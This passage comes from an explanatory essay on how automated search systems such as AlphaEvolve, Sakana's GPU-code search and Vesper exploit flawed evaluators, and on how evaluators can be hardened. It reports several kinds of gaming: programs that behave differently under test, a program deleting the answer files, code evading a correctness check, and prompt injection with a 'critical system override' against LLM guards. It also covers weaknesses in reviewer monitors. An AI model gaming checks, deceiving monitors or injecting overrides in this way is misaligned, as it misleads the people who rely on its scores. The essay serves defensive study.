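Another example comes from Charles Ofria, who worked with small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to stop his population from evolving to copy faster, so he ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population levelled off for a while but then rose again, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria made the inputs match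 those of the main environment. Programs then evolved that used random numbers to copy fast only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance.

In a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson's proxy was performance on a single chip. He evolved a circuit to tell a low tone from a high one, using 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip, and scored each design by how much its output differed between the two tones. The winning circuit worked without a clock, the regular signal that keeps most digital circuits in step. Some of its cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. It also worked worse when he loaded it onto a different part of the same chip. The design apparently depended on physical quirks of the particular cells where it evolved. This interested Thompson, who had deliberately given evolution access to real hardware, but the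 design would have been a failure for someone who wanted to manufacture it.

AlphaEvolve's mathematics experiments provide clearer examples, because the correct answer was often known. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions.

In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest number of triangles that a large network can contain for each possible number of links. A network with half of all possible links can avoid triangles if it has two equal groups of nodes and links only between the groups. With two thirds of the links, at least 2/9 of all possible triangles must appear. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links. The evaluator then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area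 underneath, which the search had to minimise.

The evaluator is flawed because the true curve bulges above the straight lines between some of its points. Halfway between the two networks just described, at 7/12 of the links, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but the lowest possible share is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. Georgiev and colleagues noticed because the area was smaller than the area under the curve that mathematicians had already proved optimal. They replaced the straight lines with a rule that never gives a lower triangle share than the points justify. At 7/12, the new rule gives 0.222 for the same two points, which is too high but safe, and adding points in between lowers it. The search then converged to the correct curve.

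Sometimes the proxy leaves out part of the objective. One problem given to AlphaEvolve, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an *n* × *n* grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The prompt asked for a construction that works for every *n*, but the evaluator tested only values of *n* that are perfect squares, such as 36. Without exploiting any loophole, AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the team ran one of them on other sizes, its results were inconsistent.

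A subtler problem arises when a search uses scores at manageable sizes to judge behaviour at enormous ones. AlphaEvolve searched for sets of numbers, in arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, that produce few different sums and few different products. For a set of *N* numbers, with *N* about √*p*, the best known constructions give about *N*^1.5 results as *p* grows. At primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better, which looked like an advance on a well-studied problem. Deep Think and then the mathematicians traced the advantage to the modest size of the sets, about 31,600 numbers.

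The relevant formula contains log log *N*, which grows extremely slowly, from about 2.3 for these sets to only 5.4 when *N* is 10¹⁰⁰. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that when a quantity approaches its limit this slowly, good scores at feasible sizes are weak evidence about the limit. Every number the evaluator returned was correct, so checking its code would not have exposed the problem.

### Errors in the evaluator's code

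Other scores are wrong because the evaluator contains a bug. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brakes a landing aircraft. The score penalized large forces because the goal was to stop the plane gently. Some controllers applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the simulator recorded it as zero. In reality, the braking would have destroyed the aircraft. Feldt found the bug because near-perfect scores had appeared suspiciously early for a hard problem.

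In another case from the collection, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with the correct answers, which they kept in text files. After several generations, perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to every program it tested.

Sakana AI, which later released ShinkaEvolve, ran into a similar problem. In February 2025 it presented a system that used LLMs and evolutionary search to rewrite common machine-learning routines as faster GPU code. The objective was code that gave the same results in less time, and the score was the speed-up, provided that the code passed a correctness check. Sakana claimed that many routines ran 10 to 100 times faster. Users who tried the publicly released code soon found serious faults. One measured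 a routine running about three times slower than the original, where Sakana had reported a large speed-up. Sakana then acknowledged that some of the code had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator to avoid the correctness check, and said that it would revise its results.

AlphaEvolve exploited an error of this kind in the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried. The task was to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator took the smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1 and divided it by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians already had a function that scores 0.37 and a proof that no function can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the evaluator's numerical method for computing areas. The exploit was noticeable because the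 scores were impossibly high.

For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A curve that has height 1 within 0.0005 of each of these points and height 0 everywhere else gets an estimated area of 1, but its true area is 0.01. Ordinary curves don't produce errors this large, but a search that rewards large errors will move toward the few curves that do. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now limit the search to functions made of steps of a fixed width, whose areas a program can compute exactly. That setup had improved the bounds in several related problems.

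### When part of the evaluator is a language model

In two playful experiments, the evolved programs could question LLMs, which made the LLMs part of the test. The first was a guessing game in which a program earned 1,000 units for each hidden mathematical function it identified. It lost 1 unit each time it computed the function's value at a point and 10 units each time it questioned an "oracle", an LLM that was given the function and instructed never to reveal it. The game ended after five wrong guesses. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team had to use a very cheap model.

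At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs worded their questions so that the oracle sometimes named the function in its reply, for instance by explaining how to decide whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. From then on, the highest-scoring programs were those that got the oracle to leak the answer fastest. The team restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the evaluator was still noisy because the oracle, a cheap model, often answered wrongly.

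The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Three guards stand in front of the doors: an angel, who always tells the truth, a devil, who always lies, and a gatekeeper, who is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap LLMs played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

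Within minutes AlphaEvolve found questions that logically guarantee $110. They earned only $83 on average, because the LLM guards could not reliably handle questions such as "If I were to ask you …, would you say 'yes'?" Clearer wording raised the average to $94. In one proposal, AlphaEvolve then recommended prompt injection, meaning text that overrides an LLM's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". A question that asked the guard to answer as if it were the angel earned $98, and one that claimed a system error earned $103. The final question contained a "critical system override" that told the guard to act solely as a truth-teller, and it earned the full $110.

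The evaluator marked down a correct solution and gave full marks to one that ignored the puzzle. The first error made the second more likely, because legitimate solutions had stopped improving well below the maximum score. The exploit was obvious only to someone who read the questions, since a perfect player also wins $110 legitimately and a check for impossible scores would not have flagged it.

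### Systems outside the test

Some candidates rely on things that the experimenters did not think of as part of the experiment. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set out to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Their equipment connected real transistors in different arrangements and scored the output signal. Some of the high-scoring circuits generated no signal of their own. They acted as radio receivers, using the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them.

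The proposer in that experiment was random variation, with no knowledge of radio. Its candidates could interact with their surroundings in ways nobody had planned, and selection was enough to exploit this. A proposer with more knowledge and a network connection would have far more opportunities of this kind.

### How one exploit takes over a population

A person can discard an exploit that a search reports at the end. Exploits do more damage during the run, because the search also uses high-scoring candidates to generate new ones.

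Suppose the evaluator in the toy engine that packs ten circles has a bug and checks each circle for overlap only with the next one on the list. Circles 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 can then sit on top of one another in one corner of the square, with the other five stacked in the opposite corner. The sum of the radii can reach 2.93, although the area of the square limits any valid packing of ten circles to 1.78. The engine keeps only its best list, so once a list with undetected overlaps scores higher than the best possible valid packing, the engine rejects every valid packing. The score continues to rise, but the engine makes no further progress on the objective.

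Engines with populations have more protection, though often less than one might expect. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper, which uses settings from OpenEvolve and keeps five islands of at most five programs each. The engine picks a parent from the top 20% of an island with probability 0.7, and from the remaining 80% otherwise. In an island of five, the top 20% is a single program. If that program is an exploit, it becomes the parent of about seven in ten new programs on its island.

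Migration takes place after every 50 programs across the whole system, so each island produces roughly ten programs between migrations. If most of the exploit's children inherit the flaw and the island drops its lowest scorers, four surviving children are enough to fill it. Picking a parent from the lower 80% then no longer helps, because every program there is also an exploit. Migration copies the top program to neighbouring islands, where it ranks first. All five islands would have the exploit after two to four migrations, or 100 to 200 programs, depending on whether the copies travel in one direction or both. Vesper's runs with the stronger of its two models lasted about 340 to 740 programs.

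Other selection rules change how fast this happens. FunSearch's preference for high-scoring clusters grows exponentially with score, so a program with an impossibly high score can crowd out all others on its island. FunSearch's regular restarts can also spread the exploit, because they empty the lowest-scoring islands, which are now the ones without the exploit, and may refill them from the island that has it.

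In ShinkaEvolve, an exploit with two children has a weight of at most 0.33, less than the 0.5 of a median program with no children. But the exploit's children begin with a weight close to 1, so the lineage can still spread. The MAP-Elites categories in AlphaEvolve's database offer better protection, because an exploit displaces only the programs in its own category.

Unlike random mutation, an LLM proposer can spread an exploit to programs that didn't inherit it, because its prompt often shows other programs besides the parent. If one of those programs gets an enormous score by exploiting the evaluator, the LLM can copy the exploit into a child whose parent doesn't have it.

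It is less clear how much harm takeover does in practice. Vesper can have a second agent review each candidate and bar suspected exploits from becoming parents. When Ishibashi and colleagues switched this review off and used the stronger model, some candidates for the 26-circle packing scored above 10¹⁰, but the best valid packing in those runs still had a sum of radii of 2.63599. With the review on, the best was 2.63599 in one setting and 2.63110 in another. Ishibashi and colleagues credit the review with better results for this model, but these figures do not support that. The exploits may have appeared only after the good packings, or the islands may have preserved enough programs that did not exploit the evaluator. With two runs per setting on one easy problem, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

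### Do stronger models exploit more?

Ishibashi and colleagues ran the same experiment with two OpenAI models and used the weaker one, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, to review all the programs for exploits. It flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none of its own. It may have missed exploits too subtle for it to detect, or flagged unusual but legitimate programs.

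The runs without review are better evidence, because they do not depend on that judgement. The top score in these runs was above 10¹⁰ with the stronger model and never above 2.63598 with the weaker one. Two models on one problem are too few to establish a general trend. The explanation is still plausible, because finding a bug in the evaluator's code takes the same skill as finding a better algorithm. Vesper's proposer is a coding agent that can open files and run tests, and the evaluator's code is in the same folder as the program it edits.

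A score of 10¹⁰ is easy to recognize as impossible, because the total area of the circles cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues automatically removed every score above 3, but an exploit that gains only a little would pass such a filter. Suppose an evaluator allows overlaps of up to 0.00001 for rounding errors and applies the same allowance at the edges of the square. A program could then enlarge every radius by half that amount and gain 0.00013 in total, which equals the difference between the 2.63599 of the best Vesper runs and the 2.63586 that AlphaEvolve reported.

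## What makes an evaluator hard to exploit?

An evaluator that lets circles overlap by 0.00001 rewards programs for using the whole allowance. It can do without the allowance if it calculates with exact fractions. Two circles do not overlap if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²,

and when all six numbers are fractions, a computer can settle this without rounding. Ordinary optimization software works in rounded decimals, so its circles may overlap by, say, 10⁻¹². Subtracting 10⁻¹² from every radius before the check removes the overlap and costs a packing of 26 circles only 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

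The table orders common evaluators from hardest to easiest to exploit.

| Evaluator | What it rules out | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof that a computer checks | Errors in the argument, for every case the statement covers | A statement that differs from what the user meant |
| Exact arithmetic, or recomputation by an independent program | Rounding errors and bugs in the search's own scoring code | Mistakes that both programs share; wrong conclusions about cases nobody computed |
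| Held-out test | Luck and overfitting to the tests used in the search | Flaws that both sets of tests share |
| Simulator | Candidates that fail under the conditions it models | Anything that depends on what it leaves out |
| Learned model or LLM judge | Failures like those the model has learned to recognize | Unfamiliar candidates, and text that manipulates an LLM |

The order is a rule of thumb. For instance, a detailed simulator can be harder to exploit than a held-out test of twenty questions.

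### Proof and exact checks

A formal proof, such as the one for Kakeya sets in three dimensions, covers infinitely many cases, but it doesn't show that the formal statement matches what the user meant. A Kakeya set must contain, for every direction, a starting point from which *all* steps in that direction stay inside the set. If someone wrote "some" instead of "all" in the formal definition, a single point would meet the condition, because taking zero steps never leaves the set. The computer would then accept a proof that the smallest Kakeya set has one point. A person still has to read the definitions, but they are usually much shorter than the proof.

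Recomputing a result with a second program has a similar weakness, because the second program will miss a bug if both programs rely on the same mistaken assumption. If both programs had joined the points with straight lines in the triangle problem, they would have computed the same wrong area.

An exact check can also be a poor guide for a search. When AlphaEvolve had to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by the number of touching cylinders, with minus infinity for an illegal one. They found that a score based on the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful. A user can guide the search with a smooth score like this and verify the final result with an exact check.

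### Closing the gaps between grid points

Some requirements cover infinitely many points, so no program can test every point individually. Georgiev and colleagues list one such case among the loopholes AlphaEvolve exploited. A function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tested it only at separate points.

For example, suppose a run looks for a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that must never be negative. The evaluator computes its value at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One candidate is

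f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(10πx).

The sine is zero at all eleven points, so the evaluator gets 0.01 every time and accepts the candidate. But the function is −0.99 at x = 0.05. A grid ten times finer would reject this candidate but accept 0.01 − sin²(100πx), which falls below zero between the new points.

A proven limit on how fast the function changes closes the gap. Let L be a slope that the function never exceeds, up or down, and let h be the distance between neighbouring grid points. Every x lies within h/2 of a grid point, so

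f(x) ≥ (lowest grid value) − L · h/2.

If the right-hand side is at least zero, the function is non-negative everywhere, including at untested points. The candidate above has L = 10π, or about 31.4. With h = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.01 − 1.57 = −1.56, so the evaluator rejects the candidate.

This rule also rejects some valid functions when the grid is too coarse. The function 1.1 − sin²(10πx) never falls below 0.1, but its guaranteed minimum is −0.47 with h = 0.1 and −0.06 with h = 0.01. With h = 0.005 it is 0.02, and the evaluator accepts the function. These false rejections waste computing time but never let an invalid function through.

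Bounding the second derivative often reduces the number of grid points needed. If its absolute value never exceeds M, the function can fall at most M · h²/8 below the straight line between two neighbouring grid values. For 1.1 − sin²(10πx), M is about 1,974, so 51 points are enough to prove that the function is non-negative, compared with the 201 used above.

L has to come from a proof. If the evaluator estimated the slope from the grid values, it would get zero for the first candidate, because all eleven values are equal. There may be no way to find L for arbitrary code, so the user can restrict the form of the candidates. Suppose each candidate is a list of coefficients in the sum

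f(x) = a₀ + Σₖ aₖ · cos(2πkx).

Then L = Σₖ 2πk · |aₖ| is always a valid limit, and the evaluator can compute it from the list. The first candidate has this form, with a₀ = −0.49 and a₁₀ = 0.5, so L is again 10π. The user can't search functions of other forms, but the check has no gaps.

### Held-out tests and simulators

A held-out test loses its value when people use it to choose among candidates, because they then select for its noise too. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good candidates scores about 1.9 points too high on average.

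*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenEvolve and similar tools on 11 problems in computer systems research, which covers the design of schedulers, networks and databases. One problem was to run jobs cheaply on spot instances while meeting each job's deadline. Spot instances are spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones, but the provider can take them back at any time. The search received feedback on 30% of the recorded availability patterns, and the winning rule saved on average 7% more than the best published one.

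That average covers all the patterns, including those the search had used, so it is not a clean held-out result. Still, no single pattern improved by more than 16.7%, so if all patterns count equally, the 30% that the search had used can explain at most 5 of the 7 points. The other patterns must then have improved by at least 2.8% on average. In a separate experiment, a search that saw only one kind of availability pattern did worse on other workloads.

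Held-out data doesn't help if the flaw is in the simulator that runs it. Cheng and colleagues also evolved schedules for database transactions, using a simulator that gives every operation one unit of time, so a schedule of 95 steps beats one of 100. Suppose ten of those 95 steps read from a slow disk and each takes as long as 20 ordinary steps. The first schedule then takes 285 units, while the second takes 100 if it never waits for the disk. When the scheduler had no time limit, the evolved schedule was 34% shorter than the best known method's, but this was measured only in simulated time.

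Cheng and colleagues recommend a cascade of evaluators, from a rough cost formula through increasingly detailed simulators to the real system. AlphaEvolve also uses a cascade, mainly to save computation. In the cascade Cheng and colleagues recommend, later stages also include details that earlier ones omit, so they can catch candidates that did well only because of an omission.

### Janus and its evolving stand-ins

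When a real test takes days, researchers often train a fast model to predict its result and let the search use the predictions. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong with green fluorescent protein. They trained a predictor on variants close to the natural protein and ran a search against it. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

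Their system, also called Janus, evolves the stand-in evaluators along with the candidates. An LLM writes each stand-in as a program with plausible equations for the task, and Janus fits the program's constants to the real results so far. In a test on network congestion with 12 simulations to learn from, the team compared how well an LLM-written stand-in and conventional models predicted the number of simultaneous senders at which the network starts losing data. The LLM-written stand-in was off by an average of 0.5 positions on the list of tested sender numbers, compared with 2.125 for the best conventional model.

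Janus rates each stand-in mainly by how well its top picks match the best programs found so far, because accuracy on poor candidates matters little. It then adjusts the rating separately in each region of the search space:

credit = (1 − α) · F + α · g, where α = n / (n + κ).

F is the stand-in's rating on past results, n is the number of candidates it has helped recommend in that region that have since had a real test, and κ is a constant. The value g is high if those candidates turned out to be valid improvements. For example, if κ = 4, F = 0.8 and g = 0.1, the credit falls from 0.8 to 0.45 after four tested recommendations and to 0.275 after twelve.

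Janus uses predictions only to choose which candidates get a real test, and a candidate must pass that test before it can enter the population and become a parent. If an exploit's predicted score is too high, the run wastes one real test, but the exploit doesn't spread. A predicted score that is too low is harder to correct, because a good candidate may never be tested. Janus reduces this risk by also testing candidates that are novel or whose scores are uncertain.

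Across five design tasks, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real tests on average to reach 99% of the improvement achieved without stand-ins. But in some tasks, including the one on batteries, the "real" test was itself a simulation. Janus protects a run from errors in the stand-ins, but not from exploits that work on the expensive evaluator.

### One language model checks another

Vesper's reviewing agent reads each program in a separate session, after the evaluator has scored it. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many of the agent's flags were wrong or how many exploits it missed.

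In the published results, the agent flagged none of the roughly 376 programs by the weaker model, so its false-alarm rate on such programs is probably below 1%. The rate could be higher for the stronger model, whose legitimate programs may look more unusual.

There is no similar estimate for missed exploits, and even a low miss rate matters in a long run. In the setting with the most flags, the agent flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If all 92 flags were correct and the agent caught 95% of exploits, it missed about five per run, and one can be enough to take over an island.

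The review also uses part of each run's budget of 40 million tokens (the chunks of text that LLMs process). With the stronger model, runs with review produced about a quarter fewer programs than those without. The cutoff at a score of 3 did at least as well and used no tokens, but it works only because geometry limits the score. A review is more useful where legitimate candidates can also reach the top score, as in the puzzle with the three guards.

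The reviewer was the cheaper and weaker of the two models, at $1.05 per million tokens compared with $9.77 for the other. When the stronger model wrote the programs, the reviewer had to recognize tricks by a better programmer. A program can also contain comments that mislead its reviewer, just as AlphaEvolve's questions misled the guards. When the weaker model wrote the programs, it also reviewed them, and may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

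### Which problems suit automated search?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that automated search works best on problems that require changing one small, separate piece of code. It must also be easy to tell which of two versions is better and whether both do the same job, and the tests must be quick and cheap. A load balancer, which spreads work across machines, meets these conditions. It is easy to measure how even the load is and to check that every request reached a suitable machine.

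Consensus protocols, which keep many computers in agreement, are a poor fit because their parts depend on one another in complicated ways. Changes to how a database answers a query are hard to check because no general method can decide whether two versions always return the same answer. Some kinds of change, such as reordering certain steps, are provably safe, and a search limited to them doesn't need this check. The grid example restricted candidates to sums of cosines for the same reason.

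To see how runs fail, Cheng and colleagues had an LLM classify 420 run records. About a third of the failures were programs that did not run or used too many resources, and about half were searches that stalled. Roughly the remaining sixth were programs that ran but were flawed, for example because they overfitted, ignored a constraint or exploited the evaluator. These shares are approximate because an LLM judge produced them.

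The clearest exploit came from a search for code that detects failures in a system of several AI agents, where some candidates got higher scores by skipping a required stage. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring correctness, efficiency and robustness together and adding tests designed to catch cheating. The follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also recommends limiting which parts of the code a search may edit and using a smooth score that gives the same result every time.

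Combining several measures creates a new way to go wrong, because someone has to choose the weights. Another of their problems was to reorder a table so that an LLM reading it row by row can reuse more of its earlier work. The share it can reuse is the hit rate. The first paper gave the hit rate and the program's speed equal weight:

score = 0.5 · (hit rate) + 0.5 · 1 / (1 + running time).

A program that takes 1 second and has a hit rate of 70% scores 0.600, while one that takes 0.1 seconds and has a hit rate of 30% scores 0.605, although it is much worse at its job. The follow-up gives the weights as 0.95 for hit rate and 0.05 for speed. With those weights, the faster program can lose only about 2 points of hit rate before it scores lower. The evolved program kept about the same hit rate and ran about three times faster, so it did not make this trade.

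The follow-up ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve three times each with two LLMs on ten problems. On eight of them, the best average score beat the best human design. One exception was copying data between clouds as cheaply as possible. The evaluator for that task only has to add up the transfer costs, so an evaluator that is hard to exploit does not guarantee success. The other exception was improving how several AI agents work together, but another table in the same paper lists a 7% improvement for that task, so its result is unclear.

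### Why the strongest evaluators and the clearest successes go together

Evaluators that are hard to exploit are often also quick. Liu and colleagues compared how long it takes to check two of AlphaEvolve's results with how long engineering tests take.

| What someone has to check | How | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices | Rebuild the full table from the 48 terms | 0.7 milliseconds |
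| 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Check the distance between every pair | 0.62 seconds |
| Rule for controlling network congestion | Simulate 5 seconds of traffic among 6,144 machines | 11 to 27 hours |
| Small cavity that traps light | Run one detailed 3D simulation | About 10 hours |
| Fast-charging plan for a battery | Put a real battery cell through 100 cycles | About 4 days |

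Testing 1,000 charging plans at four days each would take one battery tester 11 years. In two months it could test 15 plans, and picking the best of 15 random plans applies less than 4 bits of optimization pressure. A search with a quick, exact check can apply far more pressure with little risk of selecting for errors.

AlphaEvolve only accepts tasks that a program can score, so its users pick tasks with good evaluators, and its success rate on those is weak evidence of how well it would do on other tasks. Outsiders can also confirm successes more easily when the evaluator is strong, so the best-established results tend to come from mathematics.

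Much of research has no such evaluator. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve looks for examples, and an example can't show that no better one exists. In computer systems, just over a third of the papers at the leading conferences mainly contribute a faster or more efficient algorithm. In a survey of 31 doctoral students in that field, designing and evaluating algorithms took up 41.6% of their research time. The rest went to work that the search leaves to people, such as choosing the problem, building the evaluator and writing the paper.

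Some goals are also hard to put into a formula. Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how much weight to give an even load relative to speed when scoring load balancers. They suggest that future systems could infer the weights from a researcher's choices between pairs of solutions. That would make it possible to optimize for goals that nobody can write down, but the evaluator would be a learned model, like the predictor that failed in the protein search.

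## Do these systems count as narrow?

Google has described AlphaEvolve as both general-purpose and specialized, but the two descriptions concern different features. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues wrote that it was "rapidly becoming a versatile, general-purpose system", referring to the range of problems people bring to it. *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud's customer documentation, calls it a "specialized AI coding agent" and "not a general-purpose developer assistant", a description that concerns what users must supply, which is working code and a way to score it. Arguments about whether these systems are narrow often mix up such features, so it helps to consider them separately.

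### Five systems, five features

| System | Engine | Proposer's knowledge | Reach | Objective | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-WEKA | Narrow: classification datasets | Narrow: its own past scores | Narrow: settings from a fixed list | Narrow: error on one dataset | Narrow: one classifier |
| Classical NAS | Narrow: neural networks | Narrow: rewards for past designs | Narrow: choices of layers | Narrow: accuracy on one dataset | Mostly narrow: one network, sometimes reusable parts |
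| FunSearch | Broad: problems with a quick scoring program | Broad, but perhaps little used | Narrow: one function with time and memory limits | Narrow: for example, the size of a cap set | Narrow: a construction or a rule |
| AlphaEvolve | Broad: problems that code can score | Broad | Depends on the user | Depends on the user | Anything from coordinates to part of an LLM's training code |
| Tool-using coding agent with one score to raise | Broad | Broad | Broad, unless someone restricts it | One number, which can stand for anything | Broad: whatever the agent leaves changed |

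Auto-WEKA is narrow in every column, but the method it uses, Bayesian optimization, is a borderline case because it can tune almost anything that returns a score. Auto-WEKA applies the method only to a fixed list of classification algorithms, so it can't be used to plan a van route.

Classical NAS gets nearly the same entries. Zoph and Le used their controller on photographs and on English text, but in both cases it could only design neural networks from a short list of layers. The search used 800 GPUs, but only to try more of these networks. The designs that NAS finds do sometimes apply more broadly, however, since cells found on small images also worked in much larger networks.

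FunSearch is the first system in the table with a broad engine. Its entry for knowledge is qualified because Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubted that its LLM used much knowledge about the problem.

Two of AlphaEvolve's entries depend on the user. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the customer's computer fetches candidate programs from Google, runs them through the customer's own evaluator and sends back the scores. The evaluator "can be running anywhere". Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran candidates directly on the GPUs of its Frontier supercomputer. Another customer could run them in a sealed container with no network access, without changing Google's side of the loop.

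The last row covers systems such as autoresearch and Vesper, in which an LLM can open files and run commands to raise a score. Their objectives can be broader than Auto-WEKA's even though each uses a single score, because one score doesn't limit what a task can involve. The error on a dataset and the balance of a bank account are both single numbers, but many more kinds of action can change the balance.

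All five systems are narrow if judged only by the form of the score. By engine, the line between narrow and broad falls between NAS and FunSearch. By reach, only the coding agent is broad by default, and AlphaEvolve could count as either.

### The case for "narrow"

Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve is "not a general-purpose solver for all types of mathematical problems". Its developers built it mainly for problems where the goal is to construct an object with good numerical properties. Google Cloud's documentation lists AlphaEvolve as unsuitable for linear and quadratic programming, two standard kinds of optimization problem, because existing algorithms solve them exactly and will probably do better.

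These are limits on competence, which help a customer decide whether to buy the service but do not limit what a run can affect. Georgiev and colleagues also call AlphaEvolve a "generic evolutionary coding agent" in the same paper. This does not contradict their remark about general-purpose solvers, which concerns only mathematics.

Drexler's argument is about bounds. In his talk on AI services, he described AI systems as performing tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". His report compares services to vehicles, noting that a competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. The comparison depends on the condition, mentioned earlier, that the score penalizes resource use and side effects.

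A small calculation shows how the charge works. Suppose a program that packs circles falls short of the best possible sum of radii by 0.008/t after t hours of computing. If the score counts only the radii, another hour always helps, and so does another machine. Now subtract 0.001 from the score for each hour. The total loss is

0.008/t + 0.001 · t,

which is smallest at t = √8, or about 2.8 hours. A better optimizer gets closer to 2.8 hours and has no reason to go beyond it. Without the charge, a better optimizer would use as many hours as it could get.

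Many of the products of these systems are narrow. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres, for example, is five lines of arithmetic that can only rank machines. The LLM that proposes programs is not narrow, because its weights stay the same throughout a run and it keeps every ability it had before. The model used in a run that packs circles can also write emails and explain chemistry.

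Drexler's second argument is less affected by the change. A system cannot use information it never received, and a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however opaque its inner workings are. For an LLM trained on text from every field, this limit excludes very little general knowledge, but it still excludes a company's passwords, customer records and yesterday's stock prices, as long as nobody puts them in the prompt or where the candidates can access them. Restrictions at a system's boundary therefore still work when its contents are general, provided that nothing gets past them.

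Drexler does not claim that every optimized service is safe. One risky use he describes is a bad actor setting strongly optimized AI to exploit internet access for unlimited wealth, a task with no bound on time or scope. He also warns that some combinations of well-behaved components could behave unexpectedly, and he relies on developers to notice and avoid such designs.

### The case for "general"

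The evidence that these systems are general is mostly a list of customers. Besides the uses described earlier, Novikov and colleagues report quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs and a 5% gain in predicting the risk of natural disasters. According to the July announcement, BASF modelled its supply network, Coolblue improved its 28-day demand forecast by more than 5%, and JetBrains made its programming tools faster. Klarna's run examined nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks.

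These testimonials come from a seller's website, and a seller has little reason to list the failures. Even so, the spread of fields is hard to explain if AlphaEvolve suits only a few of them. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) invites customers to apply the "same engine" that Google used on its data centres, provided they can define the problem in code and measure the result objectively.

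The list establishes that the engine is broad and the proposer is knowledgeable. One entry also shows how easy it is to confuse the two. A laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to look for programs that model how mortality rises with age. In about 500 evaluations, it arrived at the Kannisto model, a formula published in the 1990s. The laboratory's director, Hong Qin, says the system had no prior knowledge of that literature. This is hard to accept unless it means only that the formula was not in the prompt, because the language model was trained on large amounts of scientific text that very probably included it.

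Every customer on the list also narrowed the engine by writing an evaluator before using it. Dmitrii Batkovich, director of engineering at JetBrains, says engineers there still own the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. Each of these uses would count as a bounded task service in Drexler's sense, so the list supports both the view that these systems are narrow and the view that they are general.

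### Can a search go wrong when nobody built an agent?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a tool can be unsafe even if its makers did not design it to pursue goals of its own. He considers software that searches for something that meets a user's formal criterion. The solution it finds can satisfy the criterion in a way the user never intended. The search itself can also go wrong, because a sufficiently sophisticated search may plan how to search, and such a plan could include getting more computing power or preventing interruptions. At that point the software has begun to act like an agent.

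These systems strongly support the first part. Bostrom cites two of the circuits described earlier, the tone detector without a clock and the oscillator that turned out to be a radio. Since then, AlphaEvolve has persuaded LLM guards to abandon their roles in a logic puzzle. None of the proposers had the objective of deceiving anyone.

The amount of search matters here, even with no agent and no intention. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a flaw in the evaluator and outscores every honest candidate. With n independent draws, the chance of finding at least one exploit is

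1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

If each independent draw has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting the evaluator, a thousand draws give a 0.1% chance of at least one exploit, a million give 63%, and ten million make it nearly certain. An evaluator that has worked well for years because people try only a few hundred designs can therefore fail on the first long automated run. Real proposers don't draw independently, and selection can lead a search toward an exploit much sooner if partial exploits also score well.

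The second part has much less support. EvoX comes closest, because an LLM rewrites its search strategy. This is the kind of search planning Bostrom describes, but the strategy does not control how many evaluations the run may use, so EvoX has no means of acquiring resources. A coding agent that can start its own jobs would have a way to do so.

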